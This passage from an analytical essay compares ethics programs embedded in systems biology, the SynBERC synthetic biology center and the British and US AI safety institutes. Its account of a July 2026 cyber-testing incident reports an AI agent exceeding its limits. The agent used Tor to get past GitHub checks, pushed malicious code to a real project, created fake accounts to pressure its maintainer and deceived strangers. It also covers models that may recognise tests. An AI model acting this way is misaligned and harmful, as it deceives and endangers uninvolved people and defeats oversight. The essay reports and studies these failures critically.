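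The institutes may have done ethics work that these documents omit. A brochure can leave out a small project that grant applications, annual reports or formal evaluations might mention. SystemsX.ch is even harder to judge, since a few of its roughly 250 projects could have included ethics research. But the academies wrote at length about what a center needs, and they would probably have mentioned an ethics unit if they had thought a center needed one.

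The academies did discuss some subjects that an ethics unit would have covered. They expected medicine to become more personal, and noted a forecast that sequencing an individual's genome might cost about £100 by 2050. They called the challenges formidable "in terms of cost and organisation", but did not discuss privacy or discrimination, which the US genome program had been studying since 1990. They also warned that systems biology would not significantly reduce animal testing in the short term.

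In Seattle, the faculty had what Hood calls a "particularly vigorous" debate about whether to seek grants from the Department of Defense, and decided to seek them. Hood does not give the arguments, but the debate was about the terms on which scientists should work, and the faculty settled it among themselves.

The Seattle institute also worked with people's health data. It tracked 108 volunteers for nine months in a pilot study, and in 2015 it launched a company, Arivale, to sell a similar service. By 2018, Arivale had 3,500 participants, and the institute was analyzing their data with the names removed. Hood presents this as a scientific opportunity. A review board may well have approved the research, but these boards do not normally ask whether an institute should study the customers of a company it created.

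Social scientists entered some of the institutes. Calvert spent long periods in three laboratories and took part in two-day teaching sessions on social and philosophical issues at a British doctoral training center three years in a row. Her research was part of programs of the Economic and Social Research Council, which funds British social science, and Fujimura also had outside funding. Both mostly studied how systems biologists think and work together. On the scale of influence, the teaching counts as discussion (level 6), and there is no evidence that it changed an experiment.

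### Why there was so little ethics research

The public was not alarmed about systems biology. The genome project had to answer fears of eugenics, and nanotechnology faced fears raised by Bill Joy's article and the example of genetically modified crops. Systems biologists mostly argued with molecular biologists, and much of their early work was on yeast, bacteria and plant roots. This explanation is convincing for the early years, but less so once the Seattle institute began tracking people's health.

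No legal requirement clearly applied, either. The 5 percent rule for ethics research covered the US genome institute's budget, but the Seattle institute's grant for a national systems biology center came from a different part of the National Institutes of Health. The 2003 nanotechnology act covered nanotechnology centers. The lack of a mandate probably mattered a great deal, since Cornell's facility promised to embed social scientists only after its funder asked applicants about social and ethical issues. But the lack of a mandate is connected to the lack of alarm, because Congress wrote both laws when people were already worried.

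Scientists may also have assumed that medical review boards would handle ethics. Hood's pairing of "ethical" with "regulatory" fits this view, though one sentence is weak evidence. But review boards would not have reviewed most work on yeast, and they do not decide whether to accept military money.

In Britain, another explanation is that BBSRC could reasonably have thought somebody else was covering the subject. The Economic and Social Research Council already paid for separate centers on genomics and society, including those at Exeter and Edinburgh that supported Calvert's work. This arrangement resembled the genome project's separate grants. The social science council also responded to the academies' consultation, so the academies had at least some contact with funders of such research.

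Ignorance is the least likely explanation, at least in Seattle. Hood had advocated and helped carry out the Human Genome Project, so he must have known about its ethics program. Some systems biologists were also open to outsiders. Two senior investigators told Calvert and Fujimura that the field could extend to the social sciences and humanities, though they seem to have wanted help with teamwork more than with ethics.

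### Norms that scientists adopted on their own

Systems biologists had a practical reason to share their models. A model of a liver cell is of little use to someone modeling the whole liver if the two models use different terms and formats. In 2007, only a small proportion of models were accessible outside the groups that built them. By then, researchers had created a common format, the Systems Biology Markup Language, and two public collections of models used it. BBSRC introduced a data-sharing policy and helped to develop standards.

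No ethics unit appears to have pressed for any of this. Biologists and funders also initiated the genome project's daily data release, so the two cases suggest that scientists will share data without pressure from ethicists when sharing helps their own work.

Teamwork also became normal without an ethics unit, helped by open laboratories and joint training. Some doctoral centers used a "buddy system" that paired a theory student with an experimental student on parallel projects. The academies wanted to go further and require universities to address obstacles to interdisciplinary work as a condition of future grants. They evidently saw nothing wrong with telling universities how to organize research, but they proposed such conditions only to promote collaboration.

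Norms on credit changed least. An institute could take down its walls and put its models online, but it could not make mathematics departments value papers on yeast or biology journals ignore author order. In 2007, when the Seattle institute was seven years old and employed more than 170 people, the academies were still asking for reform of assessment and promotion, and Calvert's interviewees were still worrying about both.

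## What happened when anthropologists became partners in a synthetic biology center?

The founders of the systems biology institutes saw little need for ethicists. By contrast, when the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC) opened in the US in 2006, anthropologists led one of its four research programs. Synthetic biology applies engineering methods to the redesign of living things. Five years after the center opened, the leader of the anthropologists' program resigned and called the center's scientists irresponsible. The center's director replied that the anthropologist had not done his job.

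### The center and its fourth program

SynBERC aimed to turn biology into an engineering discipline, with standard genetic parts that researchers could combine in predictable ways. Its director was Jay Keasling, a chemical engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, whose laboratory had engineered yeast to help make the antimalarial drug artemisinin. The center included Berkeley and four other universities, among them Harvard and MIT, and had received about $23.3 million from the National Science Foundation (NSF) by 2011.

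Three of the programs dealt with biological parts, the devices that researchers build from them, and the "chassis", or host cells, that carry the devices. NSF had made an ethics component a condition of the grant, and that component became the fourth program, Human Practices. Paul Rabinow, a Berkeley anthropologist who had once held an NSF fellowship to study molecular biology, led the program. He worked with Gaymon Bennett, who had already researched the ethics of stem cells.

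OpenWetWare's *SynBERC:Human Practice*, the program's page on a wiki for biologists, describes two strands. Kenneth Oye of MIT led "applied" research on intellectual property and on risks to security, health and the environment. Rabinow led "fundamental" research on ethics and on the kinds of things synthetic biologists were creating. Rabinow's strand was meant to inform Oye's.

### What Rabinow and Bennett rejected

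Rabinow and Bennett (2007), in *From Bio-Ethics to Human Practice*, objected that bioethicists usually had no part in the research itself, where new problems were likely to appear first. Review boards approved a study before it began, and the genome project's ELSI program, as Rabinow and Bennett saw it, dealt with the consequences afterward.

Rabinow and Bennett also criticized Leon Kass, the first chair of the President's Council on Bioethics. Kass wanted ethicists to work out what is truly valuable about human life and then protect it from scientific excess. Rabinow and Bennett thought this treated science only as a threat and left ethicists with nothing to learn from it. In their view, biologists could alter DNA without violating any deep ethical principle. They thought ethicists should ask whether a particular redesign helped or harmed people's well-being, which nobody could judge without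 following the science closely.

Rabinow and Bennett's description of ELSI was a little unfair because it left out the HapMap advisers and the researchers embedded in the hemochromatosis study, but it fit much of the program's early work. Rabinow and Bennett wanted to keep review boards and consent rules, which they thought were still necessary.

### Joint work and "flourishing"

The anthropologists proposed that they, biologists and ethicists work on shared problems from the beginning. This was meant to go further than observation, advice or oversight, because everyone would have to adjust their basic working habits. The biologists would therefore have to do much more than genome scientists had to do under the ELSI program.

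The program was supposed to produce what Rabinow and Bennett called "equipment", a practice that combines a factual claim, a feeling and an ethical aim. Their example was informed consent, which combined the claim that people are autonomous, outrage at researchers' abuse of their subjects in the Tuskegee experiments, and the aim of preventing such abuse. They wanted to design equivalent practices for synthetic biology.

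The anthropologists planned to measure success by "flourishing", their translation of a Greek word for the good life. Rabinow's slides, *Human Practices*, list it as the program's "metric". It covered the scientists' own lives as well as the effects of their products. OpenWetWare's *Rabinow lab* raises the questions of what it means to be a scientist today and how work on health or energy could add up to "more than careerism and stock options".

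These are good questions, but an engineer or a grant officer would not have recognized flourishing as a metric. Rabinow and Bennett acknowledged that nobody had yet worked out what flourishing was, or how far synthetic biology could contribute to it. Engineers could show progress by reporting how many parts worked, but the anthropologists had no comparable measure.

### Bennett at the BIOFAB

In January 2010, Bennett became director of Human Practices at the BIOFAB, a related facility that tried to standardize genetic parts and produce them in large numbers. His doctoral dissertation, *Bio-fabrication* (Bennett 2011), describes the first six months. His task was to build the organization's capacity for ethical reflection. The two directors wanted this to become routine, like the technical work. They insisted that it be "practical" but had no clear idea beyond that of what it would look like.

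The directors did not agree on how to describe Bennett's role, either. One said in public that he was there to keep the bioengineers "from slipping into nerd rapture". The other said in private that he wanted Bennett around because "it was useful".

Bennett found that the biologists best able to standardize biological parts were the least willing to commit fully to that vision of the field. They had to do difficult experiments while keeping some distance from a project that others did not consider serious science. Their doubts might have made them Bennett's allies, but he concluded that he should leave because biologists held so much more power than non-biologists. His work there ended in March 2011.

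### How the partnership ended

By then, Rabinow had lost the leadership of the program at SynBERC. According to a *New York Times* article by Jennifer Gollan, reprinted in GMWatch's *Lab fight raises U.S. security issues* (2011), NSF reported in March 2010 that parts of the center's research on security and risk seemed "primarily observational in nature rather than proactive and developmental". It said that progress would require "a change in leadership".

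About six months later, Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer and SynBERC's strategic director, took over from Rabinow. The job of questioning synthetic biologists therefore passed to one of the field's most prominent advocates. Rabinow stayed as a researcher until he resigned in July 2011. Three of his doctoral students also left their positions at the center.

Rabinow had received about $723,000 over five years, according to the same article. That is about 3 percent of NSF's grant, the same share the genome project's ethics program started with, though the $723,000 presumably excludes funding for Oye's strand.

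### Rabinow's explanation

Rabinow said the center had largely ignored the practical proposals on security and disaster preparedness that he had given Keasling in memos, papers and private conversations. He worried that someone could order harmless-looking DNA sequences from commercial suppliers and assemble them into a dangerous virus. He accused SynBERC's scientists of being indifferent to the society that paid for their work.

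Keasling called the idea of a terrorist using a company in this way "kind of far-fetched" and said synthetic biologists policed themselves. The center added that it worked with the same DNA and proteins biologists had used since the 1970s. That was a reasonable defense of the center's own experiments, but it did not address Rabinow's worry about what other people could do with the field's methods.

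Bennett put more weight on unequal power. He argued that funders required biology centers to include people like him, but that the biologists expected them to provide reassurance through public education and communication. They were formally equal to the biologists but could not make anyone act on what they said. He also admitted that the program disappointed everyone, including himself and Rabinow. His account is not independent, since Rabinow chaired his dissertation committee. But Bennett submitted the dissertation in the spring of 2011, so his complaint about power was on record before Rabinow resigned and the quarrel reached the press.

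### The engineers' explanation

Keasling said Rabinow had failed both to communicate what he wanted to do and to do it. Kevin Costa, the center's administrative director, said Rabinow never wrote a practical handbook that scientists or companies could understand. Companies had also asked for advice on what to tell the public after a disaster, and Costa said they never received it. Rabinow replied that his work was not hard to understand and that a communication plan was not his responsibility.

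The complaint about obscurity has some support from two sociologists who admire the program's ideas. In *Review of 'Designing Human Practices'*, Balmer and Bulpin (2014) warn that Rabinow and Bennett's 2012 book about the experiment assumes familiarity with difficult theory and with the program's many working papers. Some synthetic biologists called the book deliberately obscure, and others called it an undignified airing of dirty laundry.

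Sharp (2012), another sympathetic reviewer, found the engineers more at fault. *Synthetic Collaborations and Experimental Human Science* reports that the biologists dismissed the pair's concerns, showed little interest in them and sometimes responded with "outright hostility". Sharp also calls Rabinow's removal "largely unexplained". That overstates it, because NSF had said in writing that the work was too observational, although its spokeswoman later declined to discuss the decision.

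Costa's version is probably the most useful because he did not put all the blame on Rabinow. He said the center had wanted to carry out the security proposals but lacked a "champion" for them in either Keasling or Rabinow. The scientists were waiting for Rabinow to lead, while he was waiting for them to show more enthusiasm. If so, part of the problem was the original grant condition, which put an ethics program in the center without settling whether its leader would study the scientists, advise them or run projects with them. Rabinow thought he was a partner, but the administrators seem to have wanted a consultant.

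The two sides also disagreed about what failure meant. When SynBERC's research director expressed regret that the experiment had not worked, Bennett "vehemently disagreed". He argued that it had shown why such partnerships break down and what the next one would need. A failed experiment can teach people a good deal, but almost any breakdown would meet that standard if someone analyzed it well. Both sides' accounts agree that NSF had paid for help with ethics and security at a working center. The center did not carry out Rabinow's main proposals.

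### The program on practices

Under Endy, the program became known simply as Practices. According to a biography from ASU College of Law (2013), Megan Palmer was the program's deputy director and directed projects in biological safety, among other subjects. *Synthetic Biology Practices at SynBERC*, Palmer and Endy's abstract for a 2013 conference, describes the new approach. They asked researchers what interested them or left them uncertain about the wider context of their work, and trained them in safety, security and intellectual property. They wanted scientists, companies and officials to recognize their own responsibilities.

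The three training subjects resemble Oye's applied strand much more than Rabinow's fundamental one. They were easier to teach, and biologists could see their use. Palmer and Endy also planned to evaluate how far their programs "succeed – and fail", which the two sides had not previously agreed how to do. But the new program started from concerns that researchers already had, so it was less likely to raise a problem that none of them had noticed or wanted to discuss.

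The two also ran a leadership program, LEAP, for people who might shape biotechnology. LEAP's *2012 Annual Report* (2012) says that the first round "exceeded our expectations" by creating new relationships and strategies. This is the organizers' own assessment, and new relationships don't show that research changed. NSF funded SynBERC for ten years. *Synberc (Synthetic Biology Research Center)*, from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), lists activities to support "socially responsible innovation" among the center's contributions and says that EBRC began when the grant ended.

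### Human practices in the iGEM competition

The program's name, "human practices", spread much further than its method. The International Genetically Engineered Machine competition (iGEM), in which student teams design organisms from standard genetic parts, drew 5,600 participants from 42 countries in 2016. iGEM's *Human Practices History* (2017) credits Rabinow and Bennett with the term and says that the competition formally adopted it in 2008, as a criterion for gold medals and as a special prize. In 2013, iGEM added a human practices element to the silver medal. In 2015, it split the prize in two, one for work that shapes a team's own project and the other for education and public engagement.

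The medals gave young engineers a reason to take the subject seriously, much as safety by design had given chemists a reason to take toxicity seriously. The medal rules are a clear change in a norm, which is level 4 on the scale of influence. When a team redesigns its organism after talking to the people who might use it, the influence could reach level 3. But a medal criterion can also encourage students to do a few interviews to satisfy the judges without changing the design.

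In iGEM, the students do the human practices work themselves, so they do not need an anthropologist as an equal partner. Equal partnership was the part of the original idea that SynBERC found hardest to accept.

### The British sociologists

Sociologists in Britain tried a similar role and called it "post-ELSI". In 2009, Andrew Balmer, Kate Bulpin and Susan Molyneux-Hodgson joined a project at the University of Sheffield that aimed to bring synthetic biology to the water and sewage industry. Liu (2017) reviews their book about it in *This is the synthetic biology that is*. Some of the scientists were confused to find sociologists taking an active part. They expected the sociologists to represent the public, explain the science to it or mediate between the university and the companies. The project ended in 2012 with mixed results, and the sociologists admit they never quite became joint producers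 of knowledge.

The sociologists advising the students on Sheffield's 2010 iGEM team had more effect, though not one they had wanted. They wrote that they were "at least culpable in cultivating a more cynical attitude" and had encouraged a belief that nothing could change. Their unusually frank admission points to a risk that people trained to find the hidden constraints on science may teach their partners to give up.

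The failure at SynBERC also made it harder for social scientists to work with scientists elsewhere. Balmer and Bulpin report that scientists sometimes used Rabinow's name in conversation as shorthand for their worries about involving social scientists.

Balmer, Calvert and colleagues (2016), in *Five rules of thumb for post-ELSI interdisciplinary collaborations*, drew on more than 48 years of combined experience in synthetic biology. Jane Calvert, who had studied systems biologists, was one of the ten sociologists and other scholars behind the rules:

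1. Experiment together. Both sides should commit themselves before the funder awards a grant, and social scientists should usually refuse last-minute invitations.
2. Take risks, for instance by presenting findings through art and design. Funders should protect junior researchers whose jobs depend on grants led by natural scientists, because they have the most to lose.
3. Talk regularly about how the collaboration itself is going, including whose contributions count.
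4. Be open about goals that the partners do not share. Some scholars recommend a degree of concealment, but Balmer and colleagues found that it became unbearable in long projects, and they preferred openness even if it ended the relationship.
5. Be good neighbors. Partners should stay close and respect their differences, without expecting the social scientists to "get on board" with the project's aims.

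The first and fourth rules fit SynBERC best, because its partners discovered only after the work had begun that they wanted different things. The fifth is harder to apply, because good manners do not change who controls the money. Balmer and colleagues acknowledge this and blame the way universities, funders and governments distribute power. They also complain that scientists demand plain language from sociologists while leaving their own papers unreadable to outsiders. They are right about the double standard, but people who want to change someone else's work probably have to do most of the explaining.

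### Closeness without authority

Rabinow had most of what Ana Viseu lacked at Cornell's nanotechnology facility. He was a senior professor with a team, his own research program and direct access to the center's director. These advantages probably helped him and Bennett keep asking their own questions, but gave them little influence over the biology. No experiment at SynBERC is known to have changed because of their work there, so that work counts as level 6, discussion.

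Lack of authority was only part of the reason. Erik Fisher's students had no authority either, but they asked about small, local decisions, while Rabinow and Bennett asked a whole field to rethink its purpose. Companies were already asking for practical help, and a usable safety handbook might have won the two some allies, but it might also have turned them into service staff, a role they were trying to avoid.

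But on security, where Rabinow says he did make practical proposals, his lack of authority mattered more. He could not delay a project or withhold money until the center responded. NSF had far more leverage. It had insisted on an ethics program, and it later called for the change of leadership that cost Rabinow his post. Its staff met the center's researchers every quarter to discuss subjects such as biosafety, but there is no sign that it ever made the scientists' funding depend on how they responded to Rabinow's proposals.

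## How were AI safety institutes founded, and what norms have they formed?

The National Science Foundation could make SynBERC take on anthropologists because it funded the center. An AI safety institute lacks that leverage over the companies whose models it tests. They raise their own money, and no British law requires them to show the institute a model before releasing it.

The institutes have become a regular part of how leading companies prepare a release, largely because they find flaws the companies want to fix. But in September 2026 the British institute lost early access to new American models after the White House asked the companies to wait.

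### Two institutes without a founding law

Britain and the United States announced their institutes in early November 2023, when Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The British institute grew out of a government taskforce that had started that year with £100 million. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards and does not regulate AI companies. Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million for fiscal 2024.

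British ministers created their AI safety institute inside a government department, and President Biden's administration created the American one after an executive order on AI. Creating them without legislation was quick, but it also let later governments change either institute without asking the legislature. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the American institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the next month. Federal law gave the genome project's ethics program more protection by guaranteeing its share of the budget from 1993.

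In *Artificial intelligence update*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), said the British institute was founded to build a scientific understanding of what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses, to work with developers to strengthen security and alignment before release, and to give the government independent evidence. A model is aligned if it reliably acts as intended and respects the limits set for it.

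The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has grown quickly and has over 100 technical staff. Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world (cited in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). In October 2026, the government promised it an additional £120 million (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). It also promised £100 million for a national laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats.

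The institute also has better access to the government than the genome project's working group had. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She left both posts for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair.

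### What the new names changed

In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute gained a team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, in studying criminal misuse of AI.

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The Commerce Department told it to help industry develop voluntary standards, test models for risks to national security, and assess the AI systems of foreign adversaries. It also told the center to oppose foreign regulations that the administration thought would burden American companies, which made the center partly an advocate for the industry it tested.

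Both changes moved the institutes further from ethics and toward safety in the narrow sense. Testers can measure whether a model helps someone break into a computer, but they can't settle by measurement whether its political answers are fair. The British institute changed less in practice than its new name suggests. It still studies alignment, and it ran large experiments on how AI models persuade people, published in *Science*.

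### Other countries and a shared tool

Other governments followed. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organizations in ten other countries, many of which had British help. Japan, for example, opened its institute in February 2024 inside an existing government IT agency. An international network of institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

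The network cannot give its members access to an AI model. Its members have more in common in the tools they use, particularly Inspect, a free software framework the British institute built for running tests. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. Systems biologists spread their common model format in a similar way, because sharing saved everyone work.

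### How a model reaches the testers

The British institute gets access to models through agreements with their developers. It has a research agreement with Google DeepMind and advertises "priority access to top models" to job applicants. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 that gave the American institute access to major new models before and after release.

The testers then give the model tasks and record how far it gets. In some tests they turn off the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests, to see what the underlying model can do. In others they attack the safeguards. In cybersecurity, they measure the length of the tasks a model can reliably complete. According to Narayan, the institute's results from May 2026 showed that this length had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models were well ahead of the trend.

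The institute also tests open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It recently found that the best of them performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute could continue this work even if every developer stopped cooperating, because it doesn't need a company's permission.

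If a test goes badly, the institute can tell the developer and the government, but it cannot delay the release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists this limit among ten gaps in the country's arrangements. It points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

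### What the institutes publish

The British institute said in early 2024 that it would publish only some of its results and keep the details of its methods confidential. Both limits make sense because a developer who knows the test questions can train a model to pass, and a full account of how a model helped with a biological weapon would itself be dangerous. But outsiders cannot tell whether an unpublished result was reassuring or alarming.

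In practice, the institute has published a good deal about general trends, and in late 2024 it and its American counterpart released joint reports on individual models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In September 2025, the American center also published an unfavorable comparison of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with American ones.

Companies can also limit what evaluators publish about them. In a parliamentary hearing on November 30, 2026, Byrne, the chair of the committee that wrote *Guardrails for growth*, said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne, 2026, transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Byrne did not name the evaluator. If the description is fair, the evaluator was in a similar position to an embedded ethicist whose host can edit the report.

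### The June 2026 order and the export controls

In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework to give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing system. Heath (2026) objected in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order rested on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

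Later events supported this objection. On June 12, the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic had to withdraw them until July 1. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department, described the controls as "unprecedented". *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) called the episode further evidence that the country needed a more stable regulatory system.

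By July, the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that officials finalized the testing framework in August but had not released it by September 10. It was still secret a month later. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing them with other governments.

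The US government could therefore stop a release, which the British institute cannot do. But this power came from export law, and the center itself had no authority to declare a model unsafe. A company that wanted to avoid another withdrawal had no published standard to follow.

### Seventeen days in autumn

On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had tested them. Stan quotes a senior official explaining the request with "Because they're American companies". The official also said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. This concern is sensible, since a model that is good at finding software flaws will also find them in government computers.

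Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. The journalist Ross Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month the company had not submitted a model.

On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days. They seem to be counting from Politico's report, so the gap was probably longer for Anthropic's models.

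Until then, people had mostly worried that a company might refuse to cooperate. The companies had cooperated for nearly three years, and Anthropic appears to have stopped because its own government asked it to, a risk that the institute's friendly relations with developers could not remove.

### The test that attacked a real software project

In July 2026, two months before the dispute over access, the institute had a failure of its own while testing how well AI agents could hack into computers. The agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a small network the institute had built. The testers had turned off the models' cyber safeguards and left the agents connected to the internet, which was the institute's usual practice.

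A mistake in a test's instructions ruled out the intended solution, so an agent could hardly succeed without breaking the rules. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, describes what one agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, did after its permitted attempts failed. The agent noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and searched there for the project whose software it believed the machine used. The project's developers had nothing to do with the test.

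The agent got around GitHub's sign-up checks with Tor, a network that hides a user's location. It submitted malicious code to the project, then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The agent replied to the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair," so the maintainer had evidently become suspicious.

The same agent also sent people messages and files through a transfer service to get them to run malicious code, and it tried to insert code like this where other AI systems might run it. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and some of those others found and used the accounts it had left behind.

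On July 28, the institute noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Its investigation found that agents had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations, across 10 of 122 test runs (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, took two. Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five, which is much higher than the overall rate (Anthropic, 2026, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*). The institute said that no real-world harm resulted.

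### How the institute reported its own failure

The institute published an incident report on August 4, a week after it noticed the problem. In the report, it attributed the problem partly to how the tests were run. It acknowledged that nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, or monitored the tests as they ran, and that the near-impossible task might have pushed the agents toward unusual methods. The institute stopped all related testing. It now requires testers to justify internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a test.

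A second report, the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), followed on October 23 and examined why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. The institute's researchers replayed the situation in simulation and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details. The model frequently reasoned, on grounds that did not hold up, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar but less marked results. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behavior as important evidence even when a model appears to think it is in a simulation.

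Anthropic published its own analysis the same day and called the episode "a serious failure of alignment". The institute admitted that it had run a badly designed test, and Anthropic admitted that its model had deceived strangers. These admissions make the account more credible, because each side could have left the blame with the other.

This disclosure was quick and candid compared with the earlier cases. The genome project's leaders never told the donor RP11 how much of the sequence came from his DNA, and the full story took decades to come out. Viseu found that embedded social scientists rarely published their failures. But the institute could hardly have kept this incident quiet, because the maintainer had seen the fake accounts, some of the messages were public, and OpenAI and Anthropic had just disclosed similar incidents.

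The failure is also embarrassing for a body that advises others on safety. Narayan told Parliament that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the summer's incidents, including the institute's. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, another part of the same government, was already advising those practices.

### Hiring from the companies it tests

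The institute's staff include senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it has done well to attract them on lower salaries than companies offer. The institute says its unusual structure within government lets it "operate like a startup".

This removes the problem Rabinow had at SynBERC, where the engineers said they could not understand him. A developer's engineers already accept the kind of evidence the institute produces, and they may have worked with the people who produced it. The institute's testers and the developer's engineers largely share what Knorr Cetina calls an epistemic culture. They may also share its blind spots, such as treating a risk as real only once somebody has built a test for it.

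People also move from government to AI developers. In September 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she said Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, and called this a clear conflict of interest. Anyone who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason not to antagonize it, though Clifford's case does not show that the institute's staff go easy on companies.

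### Whether any finding changed a model

The best evidence that the institutes have influenced AI companies concerns safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the American center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and said it had fixed them within one business day. OpenAI also said it had made engineering changes after the British institute attacked its protections against biological misuse. Anthropic reported that it had restructured part of its safeguards because of one of the British institute's findings.

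These changes reach level 3 on the scale of influence if product design counts as well as study design. The companies are describing their own good conduct, but they are also admitting to flaws in their safeguards, which they had little reason to invent. Shared interests helped, since a company that learns its product can be hijacked will want to fix it, much as genome scientists wanted daily data release.

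The July incident's effect on later models is less clear. Newer Claude models began the same attack far less often in replays. But they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognizing the test. Anthropic might have made the same changes anyway, since it had found similar problems in its own evaluations.

There is no clear public case of a company canceling or delaying a release, or giving up a line of research, because of an institute's finding. Such a case could have stayed secret, since a developer that postponed a model after a bad result would have little reason to announce it. The incident did lead the institute to investigate why models break their limits, in addition to measuring how well they can hack.

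### The letter to the prime minister

On November 29, 2026, the institute's directors told Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

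Burnham read from the letter in Parliament the next day and published it. He said humans must remain in control of AI and proposed four principles, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI and asked the institute to publish details of possible international standards before the next meeting of the G20 group of large economies.

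This looks like strong influence at level 5, on policy outside the institute. Burnham said in the hearing that his intervention had come partly from the institute. But he had promised in September to put AI at the top of Britain's G20 agenda, and he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter was dated. Asking for the letter's publication on the day of a prepared announcement suggests that he had already decided what to do. The directors probably helped persuade him over the preceding weeks, and he could then quote the letter.

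The directors were candid even though they rely on the companies they were warning about and work for a government that wants AI to drive economic growth. For comparison, the genome project's working group had to fight its own parent agency over a statement on *The Bell Curve*.

### Whether the institute is fit for its purpose

By October 2026, Taylor was asking in *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew louder. That month, a parliamentary inquiry heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety, then from four AI companies, and finally from the institute (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

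The committee called the institute's work "invaluable" but said that the institute "is not a regulator". The gaps it wanted to close included the lack of a legal right to see models, to have companies' safety claims independently verified, and to halt a release. It also thought that government, accountable to Parliament, should decide what risks society accepts. Science for the People had raised the same question of who should decide about Asilomar, and better testing cannot answer it.

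Cavanaugh and Camilleri agree that the institute can no longer rely on goodwill, but want it to depend less on early access. They suggest it could help British firms that test AI become trusted providers, set requirements for testing AI in critical services, and study neglected problems such as how to trace what an agent has done. They don't want it to become a research funder, because its technical staff are few and valuable. Their plan would give the institute work that no foreign government can interrupt. It would also have the institute promote an industry that profits from testing, a mix of roles like the one Congress gave the nanotechnology agencies in 2003.

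The case for legal powers is strongest where a company refuses to share a model or ignores a bad result, and weaker for what happened in September. The committee notes that most of the developers are in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. A British law could keep an untested model off the British market, but an American company given opposite instructions by the two governments would probably follow Washington's. Companies now let the institute test models with the safeguards off, and legal powers might make them less willing to do so, because the institute could use the results to block a sale.

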